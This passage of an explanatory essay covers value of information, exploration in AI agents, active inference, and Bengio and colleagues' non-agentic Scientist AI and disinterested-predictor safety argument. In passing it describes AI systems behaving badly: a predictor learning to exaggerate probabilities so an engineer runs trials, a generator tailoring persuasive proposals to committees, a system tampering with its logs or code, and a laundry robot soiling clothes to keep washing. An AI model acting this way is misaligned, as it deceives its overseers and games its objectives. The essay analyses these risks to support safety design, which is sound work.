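| Decline | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Accept only if Y is on | 2 | 0 | $2 |

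The trial raises the expected payoff from $1 to $2, so it is worth running if it costs less than $1. This difference is the value of information, which is how much better a system can expect its decision to turn out if it knows a result first. A batch of 20 trials would raise the expected payoff to about $4.34.

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility. Write f(j, k) for the part of the expected payoff of choice j that comes from result k, as in the cells of the table. Someone who decides now has to pick one row and gets

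max over j of Σ f(j, k), summed over the results k.

Someone who waits for the result can pick the best row in each column and gets

Σ (max over j of f(j, k)), summed over the results k.

The second total can't be smaller, because the best cell in each column is at least as large as the cell in the row the first person picked. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxes. A government that can give each American state its best tax regime will do at least as well as one that must choose a single regime for the whole country.

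*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reports that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide to action than one based on less. Frank Ramsey had proved a version of the theorem in the 1920s without publishing it, and Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

The two totals are equal when the same choice is best whatever the result. Suppose the contractor's job could lose only $2. The engineer would then accept even after seeing Y off, since that column would give 0.10 × 10 − 0.25 × 2 = $0.50. The trial would be as informative about the switches as before but worth nothing. Two trials would be worth 5 cents, because the engineer would decline if Y were off both times. So a reward seeker that considers only one test at a time may never start a series that would be worth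 running.

Good's theorem applies to other ways of learning as well as to experiments. Good counted looking up records one already has as an observation, and Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* extends the result to changes of belief that come from thinking about a subject. A reward seeker therefore has reason to read the records first, since they are free, and it will spend resources on a test only if what remains uncertain could still change its decision.

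### When looking first does not pay

One of the theorem's several conditions is that the information must be free in every sense. Ahmed and Salow count time and lost opportunities as well as money. If the contractor's offer expires at noon and the trial takes until one o'clock, the engineer loses the whole job by running the trial.

The test must also leave the situation as it was. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When he needs it, he says he is sure it is dry because "I lit it a little while ago to make sure." Real experiments often have this problem. For example, a chemist who tests the last of a sample may have none left to use.

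The agent must also expect to handle the result sensibly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who believes a captor is about to tamper with his brain so that he will reason from the opposite of whatever he observes. This prisoner would do better not to look. So would someone who expects to learn correctly but then choose the worst option.

Whether an agent would accept free information also depends on how it values its choices. Suppose you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. An experimenter who is good at predicting people has put $1,000,000 in the box only if she predicted that you would take it alone. She offers you a free look inside before you choose. Good's theorem assumes that the contents are already fixed and that your choice can't change them, so looking can do no harm. But some philosophers value an act by what it would be evidence for. Someone who follows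 their theory will expect to take both the box and the $1,000 after looking, whatever is inside. Skyrms points out that such a person will presumably refuse the look, because taking both is evidence that the box is empty.

Ahmed and Salow add a case in which the observation itself is the problem. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point to any of 60 positions, and a glance reveals the hand's position only to within one place on either side. A bet that the hand's position is odd-numbered costs 60 cents and pays $1, and so does a bet that it is even-numbered. Before looking, neither bet is worth taking. But if the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the bet on even looks good, but it loses because 53 is odd. The same thing happens at every position, so anyone who looks can expect to lose 60 cents.

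The example works only if the person can't tell what the glance revealed, because anyone who knew it had revealed "52 to 54" could infer that the hand is at 53. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether people can be unsure what their own evidence is. A machine that logs its sensor readings and has an accurate model of how the sensor works could usually check. For Bench, with its laboratory robot, the cost of a test and the chance of spoiling a sample are likely to matter much more than the problem in the clock example.

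### Why a reward seeker may explore too little

Good's theorem is about expected value, so a reward seeker can follow it perfectly and still miss something valuable. Suppose each trial on the switches costs 90 cents. The first trial is worth $1, so the engineer runs it. If Y is off, the probability that X drives Y falls to about 29 per cent. One more trial couldn't raise it enough to justify the contractor's job, and a longer series would cost more than its expected return. The engineer therefore declines the job and stops testing. But if X does drive Y, Y will still be off in one first trial out of five, and the engineer will then never find out what the job would have earned.

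AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, plans over its whole future and so already takes the value of information into account. It can still follow a routine forever if it starts with a mistaken belief that leaving would probably bring zero reward. Leike and Hutter's proof shows that experience never corrects this belief, because an environment where leaving is ruinous produces exactly the same observations as the ordinary one for as long as AIXI follows the routine. In one version, AIXI starts with a probability of 10/11 that leaving is ruinous, and that probability never changes while it stays. Its expected reward from leaving is then at most 1/11, or about 0.09, of the maximum, so it stays as long as it expects more than 0.1 of the maximum from the routine.

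This doesn't contradict Good, because looking isn't free here. AIXI estimates that looking carries a 91 per cent chance of losing all future reward.

Even without such a strange fear, AIXI does not explore enough to guarantee that it will eventually do as well as possible in every environment. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter tested approximations of AIXI in simulated mazes. The agent lost 1 point for each step and 10 for bumping into a wall. One tile gave 100 points three times out of four, but the agent couldn't recognise it by sight. Two versions of the agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 turns. In a larger maze with several reward tiles, an agent explored much of the maze but settled on a poor tile in the lower part and never found a better one near the top.

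How much the agents explored depended on the possibilities they considered. One version was given the layout of the maze and the fact that only one tile gave reward, so it stayed on that tile once it found it. The other was uncertain about the walls and the number of rewarding tiles, and it sometimes left a rewarding tile to look for a better one. It explored more and collected significantly more reward on average. Both versions could plan only six steps ahead, so some of their failures may come from that limit rather than from the theory of AIXI.

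Designers can add exploration to an agent as a separate rule. Aslanides and colleagues describe an agent called BayesExp that normally seeks reward but switches to gathering information whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, which falls over time. BayesExp's average shortfall from the best possible performance eventually shrinks to zero, whereas AIXI's may not. To guarantee this, BayesExp runs some experiments that a pure reward seeker would not.

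### Systems that seek knowledge

A system could also value learning for its own sake. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a way to compare experiments when the aim is to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. His measure, expected information gain, is the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses that an experiment would bring. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits:

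H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the hypotheses.

Two equally likely explanations give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. If the engineer holds X on and finds Y on, which has a probability of 0.65, "X drives Y" rises to 61.5 per cent and the entropy falls to 0.961 bits. If Y is off, "X drives Y" falls to 28.6 per cent and the entropy is 0.863 bits. The expected information gain is

1 − (0.65 × 0.961 + 0.35 × 0.863) ≈ 0.073 bits.

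Another line in the records of the switches flipping by themselves would bring 0 bits.

This figure doesn't depend on the contractor's offer. The trial is worth $1 if the job could lose $8 and nothing if it could lose $2, but the figure is 0.073 bits in both cases. Lindley's measure is also not the only candidate. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, notes that there is no universal agreement on a valid measure of the information in an experiment.

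*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent whose only goal is to explore its world, and places it halfway between Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. It needs no external rewards, like the predictor, but it chooses actions, like AIXI. An early version valued observations it considered improbable. This works well in a world without chance, where a surprising observation always rules out some hypothesis, but it can fail badly in a world with chance, as the example of the switches shows.

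| What the engineer does | Average surprise of the result | Expected information gain | Worth when the job could lose $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches both switches flip | 1.72 bits | 0 | $0 |
| Holds Y on and looks at X | 1.00 bit | 0 | $0 |
| Holds X on and looks at Y | 0.93 bits | 0.073 bits | $1 |

An agent that seeks surprise will choose to watch and keep watching forever, even though it learns nothing about which explanation is true. Even in the useful trial, only 0.073 of the 0.93 bits concern the explanations, and the rest come from chance in how the switches behave.

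*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixed this by having the agent seek information gain instead of surprise. The paper proves that this agent does not treat noise as information and that it avoids traps it could never escape. The agent also learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which AIXI may never learn to do.

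In maze experiments, Aslanides and colleagues found that agents seeking surprise could get stuck at a tile that gave rewards at random, because those rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. The agent seeking information found the tile early, ignored it and kept exploring, and by turn 440 it had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze. In the simpler version, once it found the tile, it had nothing left to learn and wandered at random.

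*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, points out that a knowledge seeker doesn't have to weigh exploring against using what it knows. It is the only one of the four systems whose goal directly calls for experiments. But it would hold X on even if the trial cost the engineer $1,000, and it would be interested in the contractor's job only as a source of data. It avoids only traps that would stop it from learning, so it would still be drawn to an experiment that taught it a lot but harmed the engineer.

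### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference combines the two motives. It grew out of the free energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, which describes living things as keeping their surprise low. Surprise here means how improbable an observation is according to the agent's own model. An active-inference agent has preferences in the form of probabilities, so an outcome it prefers is one to which it gives a high probability in advance. Its score for an action is

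expected information gain + expected log of the preferred probability of the outcome.

The literature reverses the sign and calls the result "expected free energy", which the agent minimises. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) splits the information gain into information about the current state of the world, such as where some food is, and information about how the world works. Finding out whether X causes Y provides the second kind.

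*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example, the T-maze. Cheese is in the left or right arm with equal probability, and the other arm gives an electric shock. An agent that enters either arm has to stay there, but it can first go to a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Going to the cue has an expected information gain of 1 bit. Entering an arm has none, because the agent can't use what it finds there to act differently or to predict anything except that the same outcome will continue.

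Suppose the agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.6 to cheese, 0.1 to a shock and 0.15 to each of the cue's two readings. Using logarithms to base 2, entering an arm scores (log 0.6 + log 0.1)/2 ≈ −2.03. Visiting the cue scores log 0.15 + 1 ≈ −1.74, so the agent visits the cue. Without the extra bit, it would have entered an arm. If the preferences are instead 0.8 for cheese, 0.1 for a shock and 0.05 for each reading, an arm scores −1.82 and the cue −3.32. The agent goes straight into an arm and gets a shock half the time. Active inference therefore gives a system a reason to experiment, but other preferences can outweigh that reason.

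Wilson and colleagues let the agent plan only one step ahead, but a reward seeker that could plan two steps ahead would also visit the cue, just to get the cheese. The two designs differ more clearly when information is useless. If the cue also revealed when the maze was built, a reward seeker would ignore the date, while an active-inference agent would count it as a gain if its model included the date. Wilson and colleagues suggest changing the formula so that an agent seeks information only about outcomes it has preferences over, which would make it behave more like a reward seeker.

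Visiting the cue also changes the agent's control over what it will observe next. At the start, entering the left or right arm has the same predicted results, so the agent has only two distinguishable options, or 1 bit of control. After visiting the cue it has three options, or about 1.58 bits, and inside an arm it has one, or 0 bits. An experiment can therefore increase what an agent can do, but an agent with no control can't run one.

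The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith makes the best-known objection to the free energy principle, which is that a creature that wanted to avoid surprise would "stay in a dark room and never come out" (quoted in a review of *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*). Since animals do come out, he concludes, perception and action must be for more than reducing surprise.

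Defenders reply that the objection confuses two meanings of surprise. A dark room is unsurprising in the sense that nothing happens in it, but *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* points out that the principle measures surprise against the agent's model, which includes expectations that evolution built in, such as having enough food and water. A person who expects to eat, see and meet people will find a week in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might not find the room surprising.

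The formula for expected free energy favours actions that reduce uncertainty, which gives a system another reason not to stay in a dark room. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) uses the dark room as an example of a place where the senses give no precise information.

These replies work for animals, but they make the prediction depend on the expectations that someone assumes the animal has. For an AI system, a designer has to supply those expectations and can get them wrong. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes a design that faces this problem. If the agent prefers events that its model is sure about, the usual formula makes it choose the actions from which it expects to learn least, so it stays in the part of its environment that it already knows. The design corrects this by adjusting a scaling parameter so that the agent chooses actions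 it expects will improve its model. At least in that design, whether the agent explores depends on a setting that its makers choose.

Reward-seeking agents can also have the dark-room problem. Chen argues that a knowledgeable agent that finds a highly rewarding state will try to stay in it. Chen's example is a laundry robot that soils clean clothes so that it can keep washing them. The agent that settled on a poor tile in the maze did something similar by accident.

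### Why a predictor has no reason to experiment

Ledger, a pure predictor, differs from the other three because its objective doesn't rank actions. Its makers score each answer against the records, which are the same whatever it prints. A trial on the switches would improve its later answers, but its objective gives it no reason to favour running one. If somebody asks, it may be able to calculate that holding X on would bring 0.073 bits, but that gives it no more reason to bring the trial about.

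This changes if a predictor's training rewards the later effects of its outputs. Suppose the engineer asks how likely it is that X drives Y, and the predictor's probability is 0.5. If its makers score only this answer, using the logarithmic rule, it does best by reporting 0.5, for an average score of −1 bit.

Now suppose the makers train the predictor on the total score for this answer and the next one, and the engineer runs a trial and shows it the result only if it reports at least 0.6. Reporting 0.6 lowers the average score of the first answer by about 0.03 bits, but the trial raises that of the second by 0.073 bits. Training will therefore favour the exaggerated answer, and the predictor will in effect learn to get experiments done by misleading the engineer. Training gives it no such incentive if the makers score each answer separately, on records that its answers can't affect.

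## Can an AI system propose experiments without being an agent?

A predictor can learn to mislead people into running experiments if its training rewards it for what happens after they read its answers. Bengio and colleagues want help with experiments without that reward, so they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions. They see agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goals. The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one should remove most of the danger. They restrict both affordances and goals anyway, because agency comes in degrees and a single restriction might fail.

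A chatbot asked whether nickel drives a reaction can word its answer in thousands of ways, and some would worry the chemists more than others. A Scientist AI could output only a probability, and its data and starting assumptions would determine which probability is correct. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

The design has a world model, which generates theories about what causes what and gives each one a weight, and an inference machine, which answers questions by averaging over the weighted theories. Suppose the theory that nickel drives the reaction has a weight of 60 per cent and gives a 0.9 chance of a fast reaction with nickel alone. The copper theory has a weight of 40 per cent and gives a 0.1 chance. The system would then report 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If it used only the theory with the most weight, it would report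 0.9, and the chemists might skip a test they needed.

### How it would choose an experiment

A Scientist AI would look for experiments with a high expected information gain. There are far too many possible experiments to go through one by one, so Bengio and colleagues would train two neural networks to do the work approximately. One estimates how informative an experiment would be, and the other generates experiments to propose. The procedure runs as follows:

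1. An early version of the generator suggests an experiment.
2. The system draws a relevant theory at random, so that more probable theories come up more often.
3. Taking it as given that this theory is true and that someone has run the experiment, the system draws a result.
4. It divides the probability of that result under the theory by the probability of the result overall, and takes the logarithm. The estimator trains on many such numbers.
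5. The generator trains to suggest an experiment more often the more informative the estimator rates it.
6. A guardrail screens the suggestions for danger. People run the experiments that pass, and the results go into the data for the next round.

The trial in which the engineer holds switch X on illustrates what the estimator learns. The two theories are equally likely, as before. Y will again be on with probability 0.8 under one theory and 0.5 under the other, which makes 0.65 overall.

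| Theory drawn | Result drawn | How often this happens | Number for the estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | Y on | 40% | log₂(0.8/0.65) = 0.30 |
| X drives Y | Y off | 10% | log₂(0.2/0.35) = −0.81 |
| A timer drives both | Y on | 25% | log₂(0.5/0.65) = −0.38 |
| A timer drives both | Y off | 25% | log₂(0.5/0.35) = 0.51 |

Any single number may be misleading, and some are negative because the result points towards the wrong theory. But a network trained to minimise squared error will learn their average, which is the trial's expected information gain of 0.073 bits, without anyone touching a switch.

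The generator sometimes proposes experiments with lower estimates. In the simplest version, if three experiments were estimated to yield 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 bits, it would propose them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time. The chemists would then see a range of ideas, which is useful if some of the estimates are wrong.

The generator looks more like an agent than the rest of the design does because, like a knowledge-seeking agent, it favours outputs that would bring more information. The important difference is that in step 3 the system assumes someone has run the experiment. Suppose one proposal would bring 0.6 bits but a safety committee approves only a tenth of such proposals, while another would bring 0.3 bits and the committee approves half of its kind. The procedure scores them at 0.6 and 0.3. If the designers instead rewarded the information each proposal actually produced, the average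 rewards would be 0.06 and 0.15. The generator would then learn to propose what committees approve and, if it also wrote the explanations, to make them persuasive.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that a system searching for ways to reduce uncertainty might plan to tamper with the source of its information. In a laboratory, it might plan to rewrite the log or its own code to make itself certain. The procedure gives some protection, because a log that reads "copper" whatever happens gives the same result under every theory and so has zero information gain. But the danger returns if designers reward the system for the drop in uncertainty it records afterwards. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such plans from the experiments the system can consider, and have it reason about an imaginary world in which no experiment can affect the system's computations.

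Other bad plans, such as breaking into a rival laboratory's server to find out which salt works, might yield real information and would score very well. The guardrail has to catch these plans. It uses the Scientist AI again, this time to estimate the probability that a proposal would break a safety rule. Because a rule such as "do not endanger staff" can mean several things, the guardrail checks each plausible reading and rejects proposals that are too likely to violate at least one. This should work when the system has information about a danger, but a guardrail trained on the same data as the generator will have the same gaps in its information.

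Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large scale. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have used the underlying techniques only for theories in particular domains, with descriptions short enough for a fairly small network to generate. They add that most research stays within one field, so a system limited to chemistry might be enough for chemists.

### Training that ignores consequences

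In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that the predictor at the centre of this design would be safe. They call a predictor disinterested if it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. To get one, they require that training never reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the consequences of using its answers. The rule covers actual, predicted and desired consequences.

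The rule excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a predictor for real-world results. It also excludes the training that taught a predictor to report 0.6 instead of 0.5 so that the engineer would run a trial. Less obviously, a company would break the rule if it released several versions of a predictor and kept the one whose forecasts came true most often, because this would favour a version that nudged events towards its own forecasts.

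A disinterested predictor can still predict consequences, including those of its own answers. Developers can also record what happened after people used it, and add those records to the data for a later predictor. But they must not use those outcomes to decide which predictor to keep, and this rule will be hard to follow. If a laboratory drops one version because its scientists made fewer discoveries with it, it has selected a predictor for its consequences, even if the decision was sensible.

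The predictor could also pick up goals from its training text, since people often write about what they want. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert most text into records that somebody said something. The predictor would then have to explain why someone wrote "I don't want anyone to switch me off", rather than learn to talk that way. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would count as facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what this conversion has to achieve but don't provide an algorithm for it.

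### Predictions that alter what they predict

A predictor without goals still affects the world if people believe it. Suppose a bank has a 90 per cent chance of failing if a trusted system puts the risk at 50 per cent or more, because customers will withdraw their money, and a 5 per cent chance if the system gives a lower figure. A forecast of either 90 or 5 per cent would then be correct if published. The system's choice between them would largely determine what happens to the bank, but it couldn't make that choice on the basis of accuracy.

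When people react to a forecast, sometimes no forecast is correct. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is above 50 per cent, the real chance might be 20 per cent after a forecast above 50 per cent and 80 per cent after any other. The best forecast is then 50 per cent, which is 30 percentage points too low.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This keeps the forecast from influencing the outcome it predicts, but a regulator has to deal with a bank whose customers have read the forecast. The method can also fail if the imagined situation contradicts the training data. A probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined, so training cannot determine the answer and the predictor could give any number.

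In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues treat publication as an intervention. They would have the predictor predict what would happen if the system published each possible figure. The scaffold, the ordinary code around the predictor, would then look for a figure that would still be right after people had read it. If there were several, it would choose among them by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lowest risk of harm. If there were none, it would choose a figure that came close. In the bank's case, it would publish 0.05. The system would then be steering events, but by a rule its designers wrote and other people can inspect.

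A series of correct forecasts can also steer events. Bengio and colleagues describe a value that moves one place left or right along a line at each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the probability the predictor publishes for that move, as long as that probability is between 0.25 and 0.75. If the predictor publishes 0.75 whenever the value is to the left of place 10, and 0.25 whenever it is to the right, the value will drift to 10 and stay near it, and every forecast will have been correct.

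Bengio and colleagues rule this out with a symmetry. Before the predictor publishes anything, each possible future is as probable as its mirror image, with left and right exchanged, so a disinterested predictor has to treat them alike. If it gives a 0.75 chance of moving right at place 5, it must give a 0.25 chance at place −5. The predictor that steers towards 10 breaks this rule because it gives 0.75 at both places. A predictor that steers towards place 0 does not, because 0 is its own mirror image. They acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries there are, but real events rarely have such exact ones.

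Forecasts about experiments can go unchecked for a similar reason. If a predictor gives a test a 2 per cent chance of success, the chemists probably won't run it, and nobody will find out if the figure was too low. Asking which test would be most informative, instead of which would probably succeed, helps only a little, because the predictor calculates both answers from the same beliefs.

### What the safety argument assumes

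With perfect training, the predictor would give exactly the probabilities that follow from its data and starting assumptions. Real training falls short of this, and Bengio and colleagues ask how likely it is to produce something dangerous. They count a predictor as dangerous if using it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. They then sort all possible predictors into bands with roughly equal training error, and prove that

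probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The proof is short because it assumes that a limit C exists and doesn't determine how large C or R is. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a predictor that acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot severely harm 100 users, the predictor might have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each of them, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1 per cent of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or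 10^−20,000.

They say that the 1 per cent is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. But without independence the example is much less convincing. Neural networks apply what they learn to new cases, including their mistakes, so a predictor that underestimates the harm done by flattery will probably do so in every conversation. If 1 per cent of predictors had this flaw, R could be close to 1 per cent, since the one flaw would produce all 10,000 errors.

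The argument that C is small depends on the rule about consequences. If nothing in training rewards harmful results, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for instance because they happened to resemble accurate ones. This is plausible, but nobody can currently calculate C or R. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but finding none would not prove that R is small. Bengio and colleagues also say they still have to work out exactly how the rule about consequences relates to the mathematical symmetry.

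The theorem does not cover errors caused by too little data, deliberate misuse of the predictor, or interactions among several predictors. It also assumes that the guardrail would keep the system safe if the predictor were perfect.

That assumption could fail even if every proposal looked safe. Suppose the guardrail allows any experiment that raises the odds of a disaster by 1 per cent or less. If the increases compound, 1,000 experiments could multiply the odds by about 21,000, raising a risk from one in a million to about one in fifty. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total, and suggest capping the total risk for the whole system.

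### Would agents do better?

The idea of useful AI without agency is older than the Scientist AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about dangerous agents had neglected what he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driving to the user.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued against this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expected agents to be worth more money because they don't have to wait for a person to act on their answers. He also expected them to be more intelligent because they can choose which data to collect and which computations to run.

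Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed. Suppose a catalyst stops working above some temperature, and chemists have narrowed that temperature down to 1,024 possibilities, one degree apart. They can find it in 10 tests if they always test the middle of the remaining range, but will need nearly 700 on average if they test temperatures at random without repeating any.

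But a system doesn't have to be an agent to get this advantage. The rule "test the middle" fits into one line of code. If all the temperatures are equally likely, the middle one is the most informative to test, so chemists who followed the advice of a good experiment generator would also need 10 tests. Branwen's point about data is a strong argument for choosing experiments well, but a weaker one for having the same system carry them out.

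How much human approval slows the work depends on how long the experiment takes. If a test takes eight hours and a chemist takes ten minutes to approve it, approval adds about 2 per cent to the time. If the test is a simulation that takes one second, the same approval makes the work about 600 times slower, and researchers will be tempted to skip it.

Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that competitive AI systems have to run experiments and gather information. They reply by separating the part that acts from the predictor, which has to stay honest. People or ordinary code can search databases, run simulations and carry out experiments, following rules that others can inspect, and the predictor just receives the results as more information to reason from. If part of the system learns which searches to make, developers should reward it for improving the predictions, not for its effects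 on the world. Bengio and colleagues caution that training the predictor on its own interactions, with feedback about what followed, would again select its outputs for their consequences. The design is meant to prevent this, so the safety argument would no longer apply.

This reply shows that a predictor without goals can be part of a system that runs experiments, but not that such a system would perform as well as an agent that learns from acting. An agent rewarded for its discoveries might learn that two dull tests in a row often reveal more than one exciting test. Developers could include examples of this in a predictor's training data, but they could not reward the predictor for choosing tests that led to discoveries. Bengio and colleagues do not measure how much less skilled this restriction would make the system.

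Bengio and colleagues themselves report that the leading AI companies are concentrating on general-purpose agents, as Branwen expected. So far, this is good evidence that customers want systems that act, but weaker evidence that a system has to act to design good experiments, because nobody has put comparable effort into non-agentic systems.

### Planning inside a predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that good prediction requires steering, because a predictor has to decide what to work out next and notice when an approach has failed. This would still apply if people ran every experiment. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they accept that prediction and steering can be separated mathematically, but doubt that they will be separate parts of a real AI system.

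The difference between a false prediction and a plan with a bad aim matters because training corrects them differently. A false prediction lowers a predictor's score, so more data and computing power tend to remove such errors. A plan with a bad aim may not lower the score at all if the predictions it leads to are accurate.

The Scientist AI does some planning of this kind. A network that Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer picks out statements worth considering on the way to an answer, much as a mathematician sketches a proof before judging whether a theorem is true. The predictor then gives each statement a probability. The system therefore chooses what to consider, but it makes each choice to help answer a single question, and people can read the statements it considered.

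In 2025, Bengio and colleagues also gave a reason to expect that no wider goal would develop. Their method gives less weight to longer theories, so a theory with ten extra bits of hidden instructions for pursuing a goal would get 2^10, or 1,024, times less weight. This is a good argument against goals that contribute nothing to prediction. But Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about planning that *improves* predictions, and that improvement could outweigh the penalty for extra length. The penalty also applies directly only to the theories that the system writes out, not to the network that judges them. The 2026 paper concedes that this network could in principle hide a process that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

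### Who is the agent?

Bengio and colleagues accept that the system around the predictor may be an agent even if the predictor has no goals. Suppose someone connects Ledger to a laboratory robot. A short script queries Ledger for the probable results of each test, calculates which test would be most informative and has the robot run it. The script then includes the result in its next query. Ledger supplies the intelligence, the robot supplies the affordances, and the script contains a preference for less uncertainty. Together they do what Bench does. The script also gives the system a memory by keeping the results, although Ledger starts afresh with each query.

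Replacing the script with a person may change very little. If a chemist approves 200 proposals a day without reading them, they add labour but no judgement. But if the chemist decides which question is worth asking, turns down tests that cost too much and sometimes ignores the predictor's advice, then the chemist is the one pursuing a goal, and uses the predictor much as other chemists use a reference book.

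So an AI system can propose experiments without being an agent, but when somebody acts on its proposals, it becomes part of a larger system that is an agent. The Scientist AI design lets developers put the goal in a line of the script, where anyone in the laboratory can read and change it. In an agent trained on the results of its actions, the goal is spread across the network's weights and may differ from what the developers intended. A goal written in the script can still be a bad one. For example, a script whose only goal is to gain information will not take costs into account unless somebody adds a spending limit.

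## How far can better thinking replace new experiments?

Experiments take time as well as money, and a system that thinks faster spends more of its time waiting for results, so it has good reason to search the data it already has. In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that such a system would not find most of what it needed there. He was criticizing a forecast that a smarter-than-human AI would take a few hours to work out how proteins fold, then order proteins by email and have working nanotechnology within days. The forecast relied on the belief that anyone who thinks well enough about a problem can solve it, which Kelly called "thinkism".

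Kelly accepted that machines might become smarter than people and speed up science, but he held that the whole scientific literature contains too little of the right data to explain, for example, how cells age. Someone would have to collect the rest by experiment, and cells grow and age at their own pace however fast the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. The forecast he attacked includes some action, since somebody has to make and mix the proteins, but it assumes the first mixture will work.

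### How much do existing data hold?

*That Alien Message*, a story Eliezer Yudkowsky had published four months earlier, assumes that a small amount of data holds a great deal of information. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, spelling out zeros and ones. They stop after a month and a half and 4,194,304 digits. Scientists find that the digits form a grid, and after years of work two theories remain. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other as a pattern that updates by fixed rules. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 digits fit only the five-dimensional theory. The third grid forces a major revision of the physics, but by the fifth the scientists can predict almost exactly what they will see.

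Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as the most likely theory.

According to Yudkowsky, one more binary digit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, which limits what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. If each digit doubled the odds on a theory that started at one in a million, 20 digits would make it an even bet, so four million digits could in principle single out one theory from an enormous number. But Yudkowsky adds that repeated information counts only once, and that a digit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. This is why longer records of the two switches did not help the engineer.

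Kelly and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about what the existing records contain, and neither shows that he is right about any particular science. Kelly asserts that the data on ageing are too thin. In Yudkowsky's story, aliens send the data in order to teach, whereas nobody arranged the data on ageing to be informative. Even in the story, years of brilliant analysis fail to eliminate a wrong theory that the humans can rule out in about two minutes with 128 new digits. The humans later read the aliens' physics papers, which report experiments, and trick an alien into mixing some vials.

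A computational physicist answered the claim about the apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The physicist accepts that a machine could learn from the first few frames that objects exist, that they have three dimensions and that this one is speeding up. But frame 2,001 adds very little to the first 2,000, and no frame shows that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (The essay's figure is roughly ten times smaller because it doesn't divide by the apple's mass.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

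The essay also has readers consider how a machine might get relativity from two pictures, one of an apple and one of some grass, before revealing that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

This is a good argument against *deducing* relativity from a video, but Yudkowsky claimed only that the theory would be on the machine's list. One commenter defends him by suggesting that relativity may be about as simple as Newton's law when someone writes both out from first principles. Since both predict nearly the same fall, a video that supports one supports the other. That may be right, but then the machine can't use the video to choose between them, and listing the right theory among many others doesn't show which one to rely on.

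### The hour that stays

*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the online supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares, concedes part of Kelly's point. Minds that thought a thousand times faster than people would not produce technology a thousand times faster, because they would still have to wait for results. The page compares this to a three-hour shopping trip made up of two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the trip takes 1.2 hours and is only 2.5 times faster.

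In general, if a share *f* of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

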